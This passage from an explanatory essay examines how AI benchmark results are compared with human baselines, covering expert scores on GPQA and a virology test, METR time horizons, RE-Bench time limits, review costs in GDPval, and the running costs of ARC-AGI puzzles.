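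The virologists had 15 to 30 minutes a question and could use any resource except AI models and colleagues. But according to SecureBio, researchers with a failed experiment usually ask several colleagues for advice. A panel might have done much better, as the chemists did when their votes were combined. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports a smaller effect of this kind on a test of repairing faulty laboratory instructions, where the median score of 19 scientists with PhDs was 42% and their consensus scored 54%. The models OpenAI tested in August 2025 scored below both figures, though models have improved greatly since.

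Each answer in the virology test's answer key is what a few virologists agreed on, so a large enough panel would probably come close to full marks whether or not the consensus was right. The result shows that o3 was better than almost any single virologist at finding the consensus, but it can't show that o3 knew more than virologists do collectively. SecureBio also noticed a few questions on which AI models consistently disagreed with the key, and a model that was right about those would have lost marks.

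A high score also doesn't guarantee useful help in the lab. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the conversations novices had with mid-2025 models while working in a real laboratory. They found that these models often gave wrong advice and that 2026 models gave more accurate advice.

Novices with AI can also serve as a human standard. Zhang and colleagues gave people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments access to several leading models. These novices beat experts without AI on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores, though the models alone often beat the novices using them. If the question is how many people could now do some piece of dangerous work, the relevant standard is a novice with a chatbot, and an expert without AI mainly shows how hard the work used to be.

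### Four expert scores for one test

GPQA, the science benchmark behind the line labelled "PhD-level science questions", has two human baselines, one for specialists and one for skilled people from other fields. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* reports that people who held or were studying for a PhD in the right field scored 65% on the full set of 448 questions. The non-specialists scored 34%, only nine points better than guessing, although they spent more than half an hour on average and had full access to the web.

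GPT-4 scored 39% on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond when the benchmark came out. This was above the score of non-specialists but well below that of specialists, so whether GPT-4 had surpassed people depended on which group it was compared with.

The specialist score has several versions. It is 65%, or 74% if one leaves out mistakes that the experts recognised afterwards. *GPQA*, the documentation for a version of the test in a UK government toolkit, lists 69.7%. For GPQA Diamond, LabIndex gives 81.3% and Stanford HAI gives 81.2%. A model that scores 75% on GPQA Diamond would beat the first three figures but not the Diamond figure of about 81%, which is the right comparison because it is for the same 198 questions.

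Even that figure is biased upward, because a question was kept only if both experts who checked it answered correctly. If every expert had a 65% chance of answering any question correctly, those two would have a perfect score on the questions that were kept, while a new expert would still average 65%. Selection also lowers the outsiders' score, because most of them had to get a question wrong for it to be kept. By June 2026 the best models scored 93% to 94%, so even allowing for these biases, they outscore single specialists answering exam questions in their own field.

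Mixing different kinds of average can be as misleading as mixing sets of questions. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) found that AI models roughly matched a crowd of human forecasters but lost clearly to ten hired experts. It used the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, where lower is better. OpenAI's o3 scored 0.1352 and the experts scored 0.0225, but the experts' figure was their median over the questions. Their mean was 0.1573, so if o3's figure is a mean, the experts did slightly worse than o3 by the same measure.

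### How well researchers document their baselines

Readers can spot such problems only if researchers publish how they got the human score. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, checked 115 human baselines against a list of good practices and concluded that existing methods are not rigorous enough or documented well enough to support claims of superhuman performance.

*HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 101 papers that each introduced a benchmark for visual question answering (VQA), which tests the ability to answer questions about images. Of these papers, 49 reported a human baseline, but only about 21 of those gave the number of people tested. One stated a time limit and one gave the screen resolution. Nobody can repeat the studies from the published descriptions, although, as Kang and colleagues point out, the missing details don't prove that the studies were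 careless.

They then measured how much such details matter by having 153 people answer questions about 960 images from ten benchmarks. Each person saw some images for 80 milliseconds, too short for the eyes to move around them, and looked at others for as long as they liked. The question came before some images and after others, so everyone experienced all four combinations of viewing time and question order. In the main study, every question had two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%.

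| Viewing condition | Average human score |
|---|---|
| 80 milliseconds, question afterwards | 66.9% |
| 80 milliseconds, question first | 68.7% |
| No time limit, question afterwards | 75.8% |
| No time limit, question first | 81.0% |

Thirteen of the 20 AI models outscored people who glimpsed the image before seeing the question, but only six outscored people who read the question first and took their time. Most papers leave out this detail, though it changed whether seven of the models beat people. Many of the models receive the image and question together, with no time pressure, so the second group of people is the natural comparison.

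The answer format also affected scores. On 192 questions that came from benchmarks with more than two options and had been reduced to two, restoring the original choices cut people's scores by 16 to 21 points and the models' by 18 to 26, so a human score with two options can't be compared with a model's score with four.

Published human scores were sometimes much higher than any Kang and colleagues could obtain. On V*, a test of finding small details in large pictures, the published score was about 99%, but people in the new study reached only 60.6% in the best condition. They couldn't zoom in, and some details may have been too small to see on the screen. The original score shows that people can solve the tasks, which was its purpose, but it isn't an estimate of how ordinary people do under ordinary conditions.

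### Is a good baseline too expensive?

Researchers can fairly object to the cost of proper baselines for long professional tasks, because paying skilled people for a week each soon uses up a budget. But some good baselines are fairly cheap. Epoch AI offered prizes of $1,000, $800 and $400 at the FrontierMath competition and paid the other participants $150 each. If each prize was for a whole team, that comes to roughly $6,000, not counting staff time.

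Much of the information the reviews found missing would take almost no effort to supply, because anyone who has tested people already knows how many there were, how long they had and what they could look up. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks, calls for these details. Under the standard, developers without a human baseline should explain why and give another point of reference, such as the scores of earlier models.

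A weak human baseline can still establish a conclusion if its faults bias the result against that conclusion. On ClockBench, people led the best model by 40 points. Better-rested or better-paid people could only widen that gap, so the baseline is good enough to show that the model was behind. Similarly, an AI that beats specialists who had plenty of time and their usual tools will also beat hurried ones.

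A model's lead can also be large enough to remain after human scores are adjusted generously upward. In the viewing study, the best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 93.5%, while people scored 81.0% in the viewing condition where they did best. Three of the ten benchmarks have published human scores, all higher than those the study measured. Substituting the published scores raises the human average to about 86%, still well below the model's score. People who could zoom in might do better on some of the other benchmarks too, but their overall average would have to rise by about another seven points to match the model.

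The model beat human experts on LongBench v2 by only four points, and the 15-minute limit probably held the experts back, which favours the conclusion that the model surpassed them. If the experts had answered a few more questions in every hundred correctly, they would have been ahead.

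## How do the time allowed and the length of the task change who wins?

The experts on LongBench v2 might have beaten the best model if they had been given an hour per question instead of 15 minutes. A score under a time limit measures how well a worker does in that amount of time, and the ranking of two workers can change when the limit does.

Suppose an AI and an expert work on the same problem, and someone scores what each has produced after $t$ hours. A simple model of their progress is

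$$q(t) = Q\left(1 - e^{-t/\tau}\right)$$

where $Q$ is the score a worker approaches in the end and $\tau$ is the time it takes to get 63% of the way there. Give the AI a final score of 60 and a $\tau$ of one hour, and the expert a final score of 100 and a $\tau$ of eight hours.

| Hours allowed | AI | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 | 12 |
| 2 | 52 | 22 |
| 8 | 60 | 63 |
| 32 | 60 | 98 |

The AI wins contests shorter than about 7 hours 20 minutes and loses longer ones. Doubling its speed would move that threshold by less than a minute, because the AI has almost stopped improving by then. Raising its final score to 90 would move the threshold past 18 hours, and raising the score to 100 would put the AI ahead at every time limit.

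### Several attempts in one time budget

A worker who stops improving early can use the remaining time to start again. Researchers often split an AI's time budget into several separate attempts and keep the best one.

Suppose each half-hour attempt by an AI has an independent 5% chance of producing an excellent solution. A two-hour budget allows four attempts, so the chance of at least one excellent solution is $1 - 0.95^4$, or about 19%. The chance rises to 56% with eight hours and 96% with 32 hours. An AI that gains nothing from working longer on one attempt can still gain a lot from a larger budget. It gains much less if every attempt fails for the same reason, such as a misread instruction.

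### Seven research problems

In 2024, METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, found that whether AI or people did better depended on the time allowed. *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes seven problems in machine-learning engineering, such as speeding up a small program that runs on a graphics chip or training the language model GPT-2 to answer questions. Sixty-one experts made 71 eight-hour attempts. They competed with AI agents, which are models with software that lets them run commands and use tools. Both sides got the same starting solutions and computers, and could score their progress as they worked.

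With two hours in total per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent.

Wijk and colleagues also pooled the experts' attempts, so the 32-hour result is the best from four people who each worked alone for eight hours. This works like a union score, and four experts probably have more varied ideas than one agent has in repeated runs. The result doesn't show how far a single expert would have got in 32 hours.

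The agents used OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Most of their solutions scored close to zero, but they submitted new ones more than ten times as fast as the experts, and a few were very good. Both models wrote a faster program for the graphics chip than any of the nine experts who tried. The experts were more dependable. Within eight hours, 82% of their attempts scored above zero and 24% matched or beat the strong solutions METR had prepared.

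Wijk and colleagues point out that the problems had clearer goals and quicker feedback than real research does. Quick feedback especially helps a worker who relies on many fast attempts, so the experts of 2024 might have caught up sooner in ordinary research.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

While RE-Bench varies the time allowed for the same problems, METR's best-known measure varies the length of the task. An AI's *time horizon* is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, with length measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) calculated it in four steps in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*.

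1. They timed people on most of 170 tasks. The shortest took seconds, such as picking out a type of file from its name. One eight-hour task was to make a program for testing financial trades 30 times faster. The testers were specialists in software, machine learning or cybersecurity with about five years' experience on average. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the length is $\sqrt{1 \times 4} = 2$ hours.
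2. They ran each AI about eight times on every task and recorded whether it passed. For tasks with a sliding scale of scores, they chose a pass mark that represented human performance.
3. They fitted a curve to each AI's results that predicts its chance of success from the length of the task.
4. They read off the length at which the curve passes through 50%.

The curve can be written in terms of the odds of success, meaning the chance of success $p$ divided by the chance of failure:

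$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \left(\frac{h}{t}\right)^{\beta}$$

Here $t$ is the task's length, $h$ is the AI's horizon and $\beta$ is how steeply its success falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$, the odds are even, so the AI succeeds 50% of the time. An 80% success rate means odds of 4. With a two-hour horizon and a $\beta$ of 0.86, the AI would succeed on 80% of 24-minute tasks and 20% of ten-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be five times shorter than its 50% horizon, which is typical, as Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons to be four to six times shorter.

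GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, from 2025, had one of 110 minutes. Over that period the horizon of the leading models doubled about every seven months. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that it now grows about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024.

However, multiplying a task's length by the same factor doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

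### What a two-hour horizon does not mean

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long an AI can work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

An AI with a two-hour horizon may always pass some two-hour tasks and always fail others, rather than having an even chance on each. GPT-5, whose horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, always passed about a third of the tasks that were 90 minutes to three hours long, always failed about a third and had mixed results on the rest. More attempts would help mainly with the mixed third. Even with unlimited attempts and a perfect way to pick the best, its success rate on these tasks might rise only from about a half to two thirds.

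The two hours are also how long the work takes a newcomer, because METR's testers knew the field but not the project, like a new employee or freelancer. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors real faults to fix in METR's own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. The AI agents' results fitted the contractors' times. Work that takes a contractor two hours could therefore take a maintainer only 7 to 24 minutes.

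Long tasks in METR's sense can't be split up and worked on in parallel. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people or AI runs could each do one. METR's typical long task is more like tracking down a fault in a complicated system, where each repair reveals another problem.

Finally, the measurements come mostly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to METR, horizons for mathematics are similar, but those for using a computer by looking at the screen are 40 to 100 times shorter. An AI with a five-hour horizon in software might have a horizon of only three to eight minutes on such screen-based tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes.

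In some kinds of work, a task's length hardly predicts whether a model will succeed. OpenAI found no correlation between the price of freelance programming jobs and whether a model could do them. Price should roughly follow the hours a job takes. The Remote Labor Index showed something similar for design and multimedia projects, so a time horizon may not be a useful measure there.

### Running out of long tasks

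METR's estimates have become much less precise as the models have improved. METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later, reached about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the interval for that estimate as 5.3 to 66 hours.

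The intervals widen because a curve is easiest to place when an AI passes some tasks and fails others of similar length. Once it passes nearly all the tasks, the 50% point falls at lengths where there are few tasks or none. METR's set has only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 long tasks and relied on estimates for the others. In May 2026 it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

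A month later, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to the model's abilities. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's evaluations in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. The update showed continued exponential growth in some abilities but weaker results on work that required judgement. When models had to design new tests of AI, METR's staff considered none of the tests useful.

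The choice of curve also changes the estimates. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) found that other reasonable curves would cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%, which would reduce a 12-hour horizon to about eight hours. The same choices could double the 80% horizons. But *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* argues that METR's 80% horizons are already about ten times too long, because tasks of the same length vary so much in difficulty.

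That dispute affects a prominent criticism of METR's chart. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated METR horizons with data on AI's performance at work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolations for the same models were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Staff at these companies know their projects well, so we should expect a large gap, given METR's comparison of contractors with maintainers. Naam's figures are a good reason not to read METR's horizons as hours of an experienced employee's work, but they are weaker evidence that METR measured its own tasks badly.

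The trend in AI time horizons is more reliable than any single estimate. METR ignores failed human attempts, so if a third person gives up on the two-hour task after six hours, its length stays at two hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that counting the failures lengthens AI horizons by 28% to 47%. Replacing the typical tester with a noticeably faster or slower one shifts them by a factor of 2.3 either way. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that affects all the models equally doesn't change their rate of improvement. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR used stronger testers for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler couldn't check.

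### Has the crossing point moved?

Time horizons offer indirect evidence of what has happened to the crossing point in RE-Bench since 2024. Kwa and colleagues included RE-Bench's seven problems in their task set and counted each as an eight-hour task. To pass one, an AI had to reach the average score of people who had worked on it for seven to nine hours.

The fitted curve gives o3, with its 110-minute horizon, a pass rate of roughly 20% on eight-hour tasks, and Opus 4.6, with its 12-hour horizon, a little over 50%. These rates are for single attempts, and an agent that works several times as fast as a person can make more than one in eight hours. If two attempts each had an independent 50% chance of passing, at least one would pass 75% of the time.

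Agents have therefore very probably overtaken the average expert at eight hours, although the curve covers all of METR's tasks and could be wrong for these seven. At 32 hours, agents are compared with the best of four experts, a higher standard than METR's pass mark. The newest models are much stronger than Opus 4.6 and may well meet that standard.

People still have some advantage in longer, less tidy research. METR found that Mythos 5 chose poorly which measures of success to focus on in an open-ended research task, and thought it probably couldn't automate projects of several weeks fully and reliably. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step up on tasks whose results can be checked, mainly because it did so well in a contest to train a small language model. METR still considered it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. But full automation is a higher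 bar than beating one researcher given the same number of weeks, and nobody has tested the latter. The time limit beyond which people beat AI has apparently risen from a few hours to more than a working day, and in research with quick, clear feedback there may no longer be one.

### Comparing AI with METR's own testers

METR's usual measure uses a fixed standard of 50% success, which its human testers often failed to meet. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* applied METR's method to the testers' successes and failures and found a 50% horizon of 98 minutes. GPT-5's was 137 minutes, so it was already ahead of the testers by that measure.

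The post proposes a different horizon: the longest task on which an AI is more reliable than the testers. This is the length at which the two fitted curves cross. If $h_A$ and $\beta_A$ describe the AI's curve and $h_H$ and $\beta_H$ describe the human one, the crossing length $t^*$ satisfies

$$\ln t^* = \frac{\beta_A \ln h_A - \beta_H \ln h_H}{\beta_A - \beta_H}$$

$\beta$ was about 0.82 for GPT-5 and 0.55 for the human testers, so the testers' success fell more slowly as tasks got longer. The formula gives both a success rate of about 36% on tasks of 271 minutes, or about 4.5 hours, which is roughly double GPT-5's usual horizon.

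This human-relative horizon had doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the usual one over the same period. It can also become infinite, because an AI that starts ahead of people and whose success rate falls no faster than theirs will lead at every task length. The post therefore predicted faster-than-exponential growth. A statistical comparison supported this, although the result depended on which early models were included.

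Claude Opus 4.5 then came very close to this limit, with a $\beta$ almost the same as the testers' and a human-relative horizon of 444 billion minutes, or about 840,000 years. According to the post, this number should not be taken literally. When the two $\beta$ values are nearly equal, the formula divides by a number close to zero, so a tiny error in either value changes the result enormously. The fitted curves also predict that both people and AI would fail almost all tasks that long.

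METR has generally played down its testers' success rates because the testers had too little incentive to persist with long tasks. *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks* reports that METR paid people extra for speed or success but let them give up, and giving up early may have been sensible for someone who could earn more on another task. People also had a limit of eight hours, so a person who needed nine would have counted as a failure, while the AI systems had no time limit.

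The post accepts that the human data are weak but argues that they are still a better guide to human-level ability than a fixed 50% success rate. The testers' curve implies that people would succeed at about 3% of month-long tasks of the kind METR uses, so it would be odd to require 50% from an AI before calling it human-level. Month-long projects at work succeed far more than 3% of the time, but the post argues that they may consist of many routine parts, whereas a month-long task on METR's scale might be closer to proving a difficult theorem.

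The post also recalculated the results with higher human success rates on 16-hour tasks, to allow for better-motivated people. The table's 80% horizon for Opus 4.5 comes from applying the same method to the published figures. The dates come from a forecast made before Opus 4.5's results.

| Human success rate on 16-hour tasks | Human-relative horizon of Opus 4.5 | Forecast date for AI to lead at every length |
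|---|---|---|
| 22% (from the testers' curve) | 444 billion minutes | September 2026 |
| 50% (assumed) | 36 minutes | December 2026 |
| 80% (assumed) | about 6 minutes | April 2027 |

The forecast moves by only a few months, but this depends on assuming that growth is faster than exponential. The comparison between Opus 4.5 and people changes much more. If motivated people would complete half of the 16-hour tasks instead of 22%, they would be more reliable than Opus 4.5 on anything longer than 36 minutes. The same change would put GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which was far behind Opus 4.5 on the original data, slightly ahead of it, with a horizon of 39 minutes.

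METR's objection therefore seems decisive against any claim that Opus 4.5 had overtaken people on long tasks. The post is still right that a 50% horizon can't show when AI matches people, because nobody based the 50% threshold on how often people succeed. Paying people well to finish 16-hour tasks and recording how many succeed could settle much of the disagreement.

### When speed is worth having

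Speed is part of doing a task well when a late answer is worth less. An interpreter at a live meeting has seconds to respond, and an engineer whose company's website has crashed would rather have a rough fix in five minutes than an elegant one tomorrow. A short time limit is the right test for such work, and an AI that would lose to a person if both had eight hours can still be the better choice.

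Time horizons don't help much with this question because they don't measure how long the AI takes. Two systems with four-hour horizons get the same score on METR's chart even if one finishes a task in ten minutes and the other needs three hours.

Speed also matters less when most of the time goes on waiting for something else, such as a training run.

When there is no hurry, an AI's speed is useful mainly for making more attempts, and their value depends on how well someone can pick out the good ones. In RE-Bench, anyone could run the scoring program and keep the best solution. Suppose instead that 5% of attempts are right and a checker accepts every right answer but also one in ten wrong answers. An accepted answer is then right only about 34% of the time, however many attempts the AI makes. A person would have to check the accepted answers more closely, which can take a long time. GDPval's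 graders needed more than an hour for each comparison. At that pace, choosing among seven attempts at an average task would take a professional about as long as doing the work.

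## Does the cost of the result change the verdict?

When a professional has to check an AI's work, the checking can cost far more than the work itself. The price of an attempt is then a poor guide to the price of a usable result. A better measure is the *cost per accepted result*, which is the total spent on attempts, checking and repairs divided by the number of accepted results.

Suppose a person does a job for $300. An AI attempt costs $2 and succeeds half the time, and checking whether it succeeded takes $60 of someone's time.

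| Way of working | Cost per accepted result | Person's cost compared with it |
|---|---|---|
| Count only the price of one attempt | $2 | 150 to 1 |
| Retry until an attempt passes the check | $124 | 2.4 to 1 |
| Try once, then do the failures by hand | $212 | 1.4 to 1 |

Write $H$ for the person's cost, $M$ for the model's attempt, $R$ for the review and $w$ for the chance that an attempt succeeds. The last two rows come from

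$$\text{retrying: } \frac{M+R}{w} \qquad\qquad \text{one attempt, then by hand: } M+R+(1-w)H$$

Retrying takes two attempts on average here, and someone has to check each one. The formula assumes that every new attempt has the same 50% chance of success, so retrying costs more if the AI keeps making the same mistake.

Repairing failed attempts can be cheaper than either method. If a person can fix one for $100 instead of starting again, the average cost falls to $112.

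Whether the AI tries once or retries, using it saves money only if an attempt and its check together cost less than the person's price multiplied by the AI's chance of success. That product is $150 here, so the AI stops being worth using once a check costs more than $148.

Half the attempts fail in this example, so even with free checking the ratio would be 75 to 1 rather than 150 to 1. It would be 73 to 1 if a check cost five cents, and 37.5 to 1 if a check cost as much as an attempt. The price of a single attempt is therefore a fair guide to the cost of a result only if the AI rarely fails and checking costs much less than an attempt. Programmers come close to meeting these conditions when automatic tests can show whether code works, as does anyone whose task matters too little to need checking.

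Checking only a sample of the results would also save money. If the AI always succeeded and someone checked one result in ten, each result would cost $8. It is hard to know that the AI always succeeds, though. Claude Opus 5 got all 20 of its attempts right in the accounting study described earlier, but that record is still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 14%.

### What GDPval's savings come to

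OpenAI announced at the launch of GDPval, its test of professional assignments, that leading models could do the tasks "roughly 100x faster and 100x cheaper than industry experts". It added that these figures covered only the models' running time and price, and left out human oversight, repeated attempts and the work of fitting the results into a workplace.

Patwardhan and colleagues estimated how much of the savings from using AI would remain after review and rework. The average task took a professional 404 minutes, worth $361 at the median wage for the occupation. Reviewing an AI's version took 109 minutes, worth $86. They counted an AI's attempt as a success if it beat the professional's work in the comparison. In the table, a figure below 1 means using the AI costs more than not using it.

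| Model | Win rate | Times cheaper, price only | Times cheaper, one attempt, then by hand | Times cheaper, retrying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 5,172 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1,265 | 1.06 | 1.22 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 480 | 1.13 | 1.47 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 474 | 1.18 | 1.63 |

GPT-4o was by far the cheapest of the four models to run, but the only one that would have lost money. It cost about seven cents a task but won only one comparison in eight, so a professional would have needed eight reviews, costing nearly $700, to get one success. At these prices, a model has to win about 24% of the time to save money. Reviews and retries also reduce the time savings. GPT-5 was 90 times faster than a professional on running time alone, but only 1.39 times faster with reviews and retries included.

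A lower price for the model would barely change this. GPT-5's own work cost about 76 cents a task, and making it free would leave the ratio at about 1.6 to 1. Even a free model that never failed would reach at most 4.2 to 1 if every result still needed an $86 review. With GPT-5.5's later win-or-tie rate of 84.9%, the ratio would be about 3.5 to 1 if reviews still took as long.

Several of the assumptions disadvantage the AI. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that a real user would improve the instructions after each failure and get faster at reviewing. They also left out the cost of checking the professional's work, although many workplaces do check it. And they counted every lost comparison as a failure, although most of GPT-5's losing work was usable. If a client accepted any usable work, GPT-5 would succeed about 82% of the time, and the ratio would be 3.4 to 1.

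Leaving out the cost of catastrophic mistakes favours the AI. Graders rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing work as catastrophic, or roughly 2% of all its work. A reviewer should catch most of these mistakes. But if a $10,000 mistake slipped through once in a hundred jobs, it would add $100 to the average cost of a job, which is most of the roughly $140 saved by retrying with GPT-5.

All of these figures were calculated from averages, since nobody observed professionals working this way. They still make a 100-fold saving very unlikely for work that an expert has to read, and a two- to fourfold saving quite plausible with recent models.

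### o3 and the $3,000 puzzles

In professional work, most of the cost is human time. The best-known argument about AI's own running costs concerns ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few examples, typically three, of one coloured grid turning into another. The solver has two tries to find the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, so there is little to memorise.

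In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% on a set of 100 puzzles, far above earlier systems. It made 1,024 attempts at each puzzle and used 5.7 billion tokens (fragments of text) in total. This cost roughly $3,000 a puzzle by the first estimate and more by later ones, compared with about $5 for a person.

A single attempt by o3 therefore cost about $3, less than the person. The expense came from making a thousand of them.

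Whether o3's score of 87.5% was better than people's depends on which people were tested and on which puzzles. *H-ARC* (LeGris and Vong, 2024) tested 1,729 people on the original puzzles. Participants averaged 76.2% on the 400 training puzzles and 64.2% on the 400 harder puzzles in the public evaluation set. The 64% is a fairer comparison for o3 than the 76% sometimes used, because o3 was also tested on evaluation puzzles, though from a separate set. At 64%, a person paid $5 an attempt costs about $8 per solved puzzle, while o3 cost about $3,400, over 400 times as much.

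Small panels did much better than the crowd. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) report in *ARC Prize 2025* that two people who tried the private evaluation puzzles scored 97% and 98%, and together solved every puzzle. o3 scored well above the average crowd worker but below both of these people.

For ARC-AGI-2, a harder set released in 2025, the designers kept only puzzles that at least two members of the public had solved, out of the two to ten who tried each. The human score of 100% therefore combines the successes of everyone who tried, on puzzles chosen because people had solved them. If ten people tried every puzzle and only two solved each, the average person would score 20%.

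### Why the prize limits spending

ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the tests, holds a yearly contest that limits each entry's computing budget. According to its *Leaderboard*, the limit is $50 for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each. The leaderboard lists only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run. At $3,000 a puzzle, o3's run would have cost $300,000.

ARC Prize limits spending because it considers solving problems with few resources part of intelligence. Chollet's definition of general intelligence as the efficient learning of new skills reflects the same idea. The limit also prevents the contest from going to whoever can pay for the most attempts.

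Dollars are an awkward measure of intelligence. If the price of computer chips halves, every system looks twice as efficient without having changed. A dollar limit makes more sense as a test of whether a method is practical.

Costs can rise steeply with the score, as the results from 2025 show. Poetiq, an AI company, wrote software that made Google's Gemini 3 Pro check and revise its answers repeatedly. The last column is the cost per puzzle divided by the share of puzzles solved.

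| System on ARC-AGI-2 | Score | Cost per puzzle | Cost per solved puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best contest entry of 2025 | 24% | $0.20 | $0.83 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | $0.81 | $2.61 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's software | 54% | $31 | $57 |

Poetiq's software raised the cost 38-fold, and each additional puzzle it solved cost about $131. The extra cost would still be worth paying for someone who needed those answers and had no other way to get them.

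ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* gives the contest's target as 85% on the private puzzles within the contest's limits. In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues thought that reaching that score had become mainly an engineering problem, but that reaching it efficiently still required fundamental science and new ideas.

Four teams passed it before the year ended. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%. If the winning program used the whole budget, each solved puzzle cost about 46 cents, less than a tenth of what a person charged for the easier puzzles of the original set.

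The engineering seems to have gone further than Chollet and colleagues expected. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22% on the contest's public leaderboard. The entry ran a compressed version of a freely available language model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, for twelve hours on four small graphics chips. Several copies of the model wrote and tested programs for each puzzle, and another inspected their solutions. Frieder attributes the score to many such choices together rather than to any single one.

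The 46 cents covers only running the program, not training the language model or the months that teams spent on their entries. The contest also paid out nearly $1 million in prizes. These costs would hardly matter if they were spread over millions of puzzles, but for 120 puzzles, hiring people would have been far cheaper.

### Money, moves and energy on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, the test with unfamiliar games and no instructions, came out in March 2026. The leading models GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both scored below 1% at first, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*.

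ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the cost of Astra's far better runs in September. The run that scored 62.7%, mentioned earlier, cost $26,098, and the one that scored 99.9%, with its reasoning preserved, cost $18,817. Under the standard conditions, more reasoning also made the run cheaper. With reasoning turned off, Astra scored 35.2% and the run cost $49,791. A player who understands a game probably wastes fewer moves, and every move costs money.

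ARC Prize paid its human players $115 for a 90-minute session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they completed. That comes to nearly $18 per completed game. Astra's cheaper run cost enough to pay people for more than a thousand completed games at that rate, so people were almost certainly cheaper.

In a run that scored 98.6%, Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The human median includes only people who finished the level, which makes people look better than they would if everyone were included, so Astra's lead in moves is convincing.

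ARC Prize also suggests comparing AI's cost with the energy that a player's brain uses. At household electricity prices, that energy costs less than a tenth of a cent per game. But an AI company's price also covers chips, buildings and profit, so the comparison favours people. It may interest someone studying how brains and computers work, but it is less relevant to an employer, who has to pay the player's wage.

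The newest scores depend on the same difference in conditions. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% when its reasoning was preserved and 70.3% when it was not, and that Claude Fable 5.2 leads under the standard conditions with 81.2%. The best contest entry, which ran on limited hardware, scored 72.56%. The $700,000 grand prize for ARC-AGI-3 is still unclaimed.

### How long a cost objection lasts

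The cost of solving the puzzles fell unusually fast, but the trend is general. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill. The cost of a given score fell by 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond cost about 30 cents a question with o3. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for 0.04 cents a question.

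The price of reaching a given score falls fastest when the score is new, by about 75-fold a year. Two years later, the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch up.

If an AI costs $k$ times as much as a person and its price falls by a factor of $f$ each year, the two cost the same after $\ln k / \ln f$ years.

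| AI's cost compared with a person's | Time to equal cost at 13-fold a year | At 4.7-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 11 months | 18 months |
| 100 times | 22 months | 3 years |
| 1,000 times | 2 years 8 months | 4 years 6 months |

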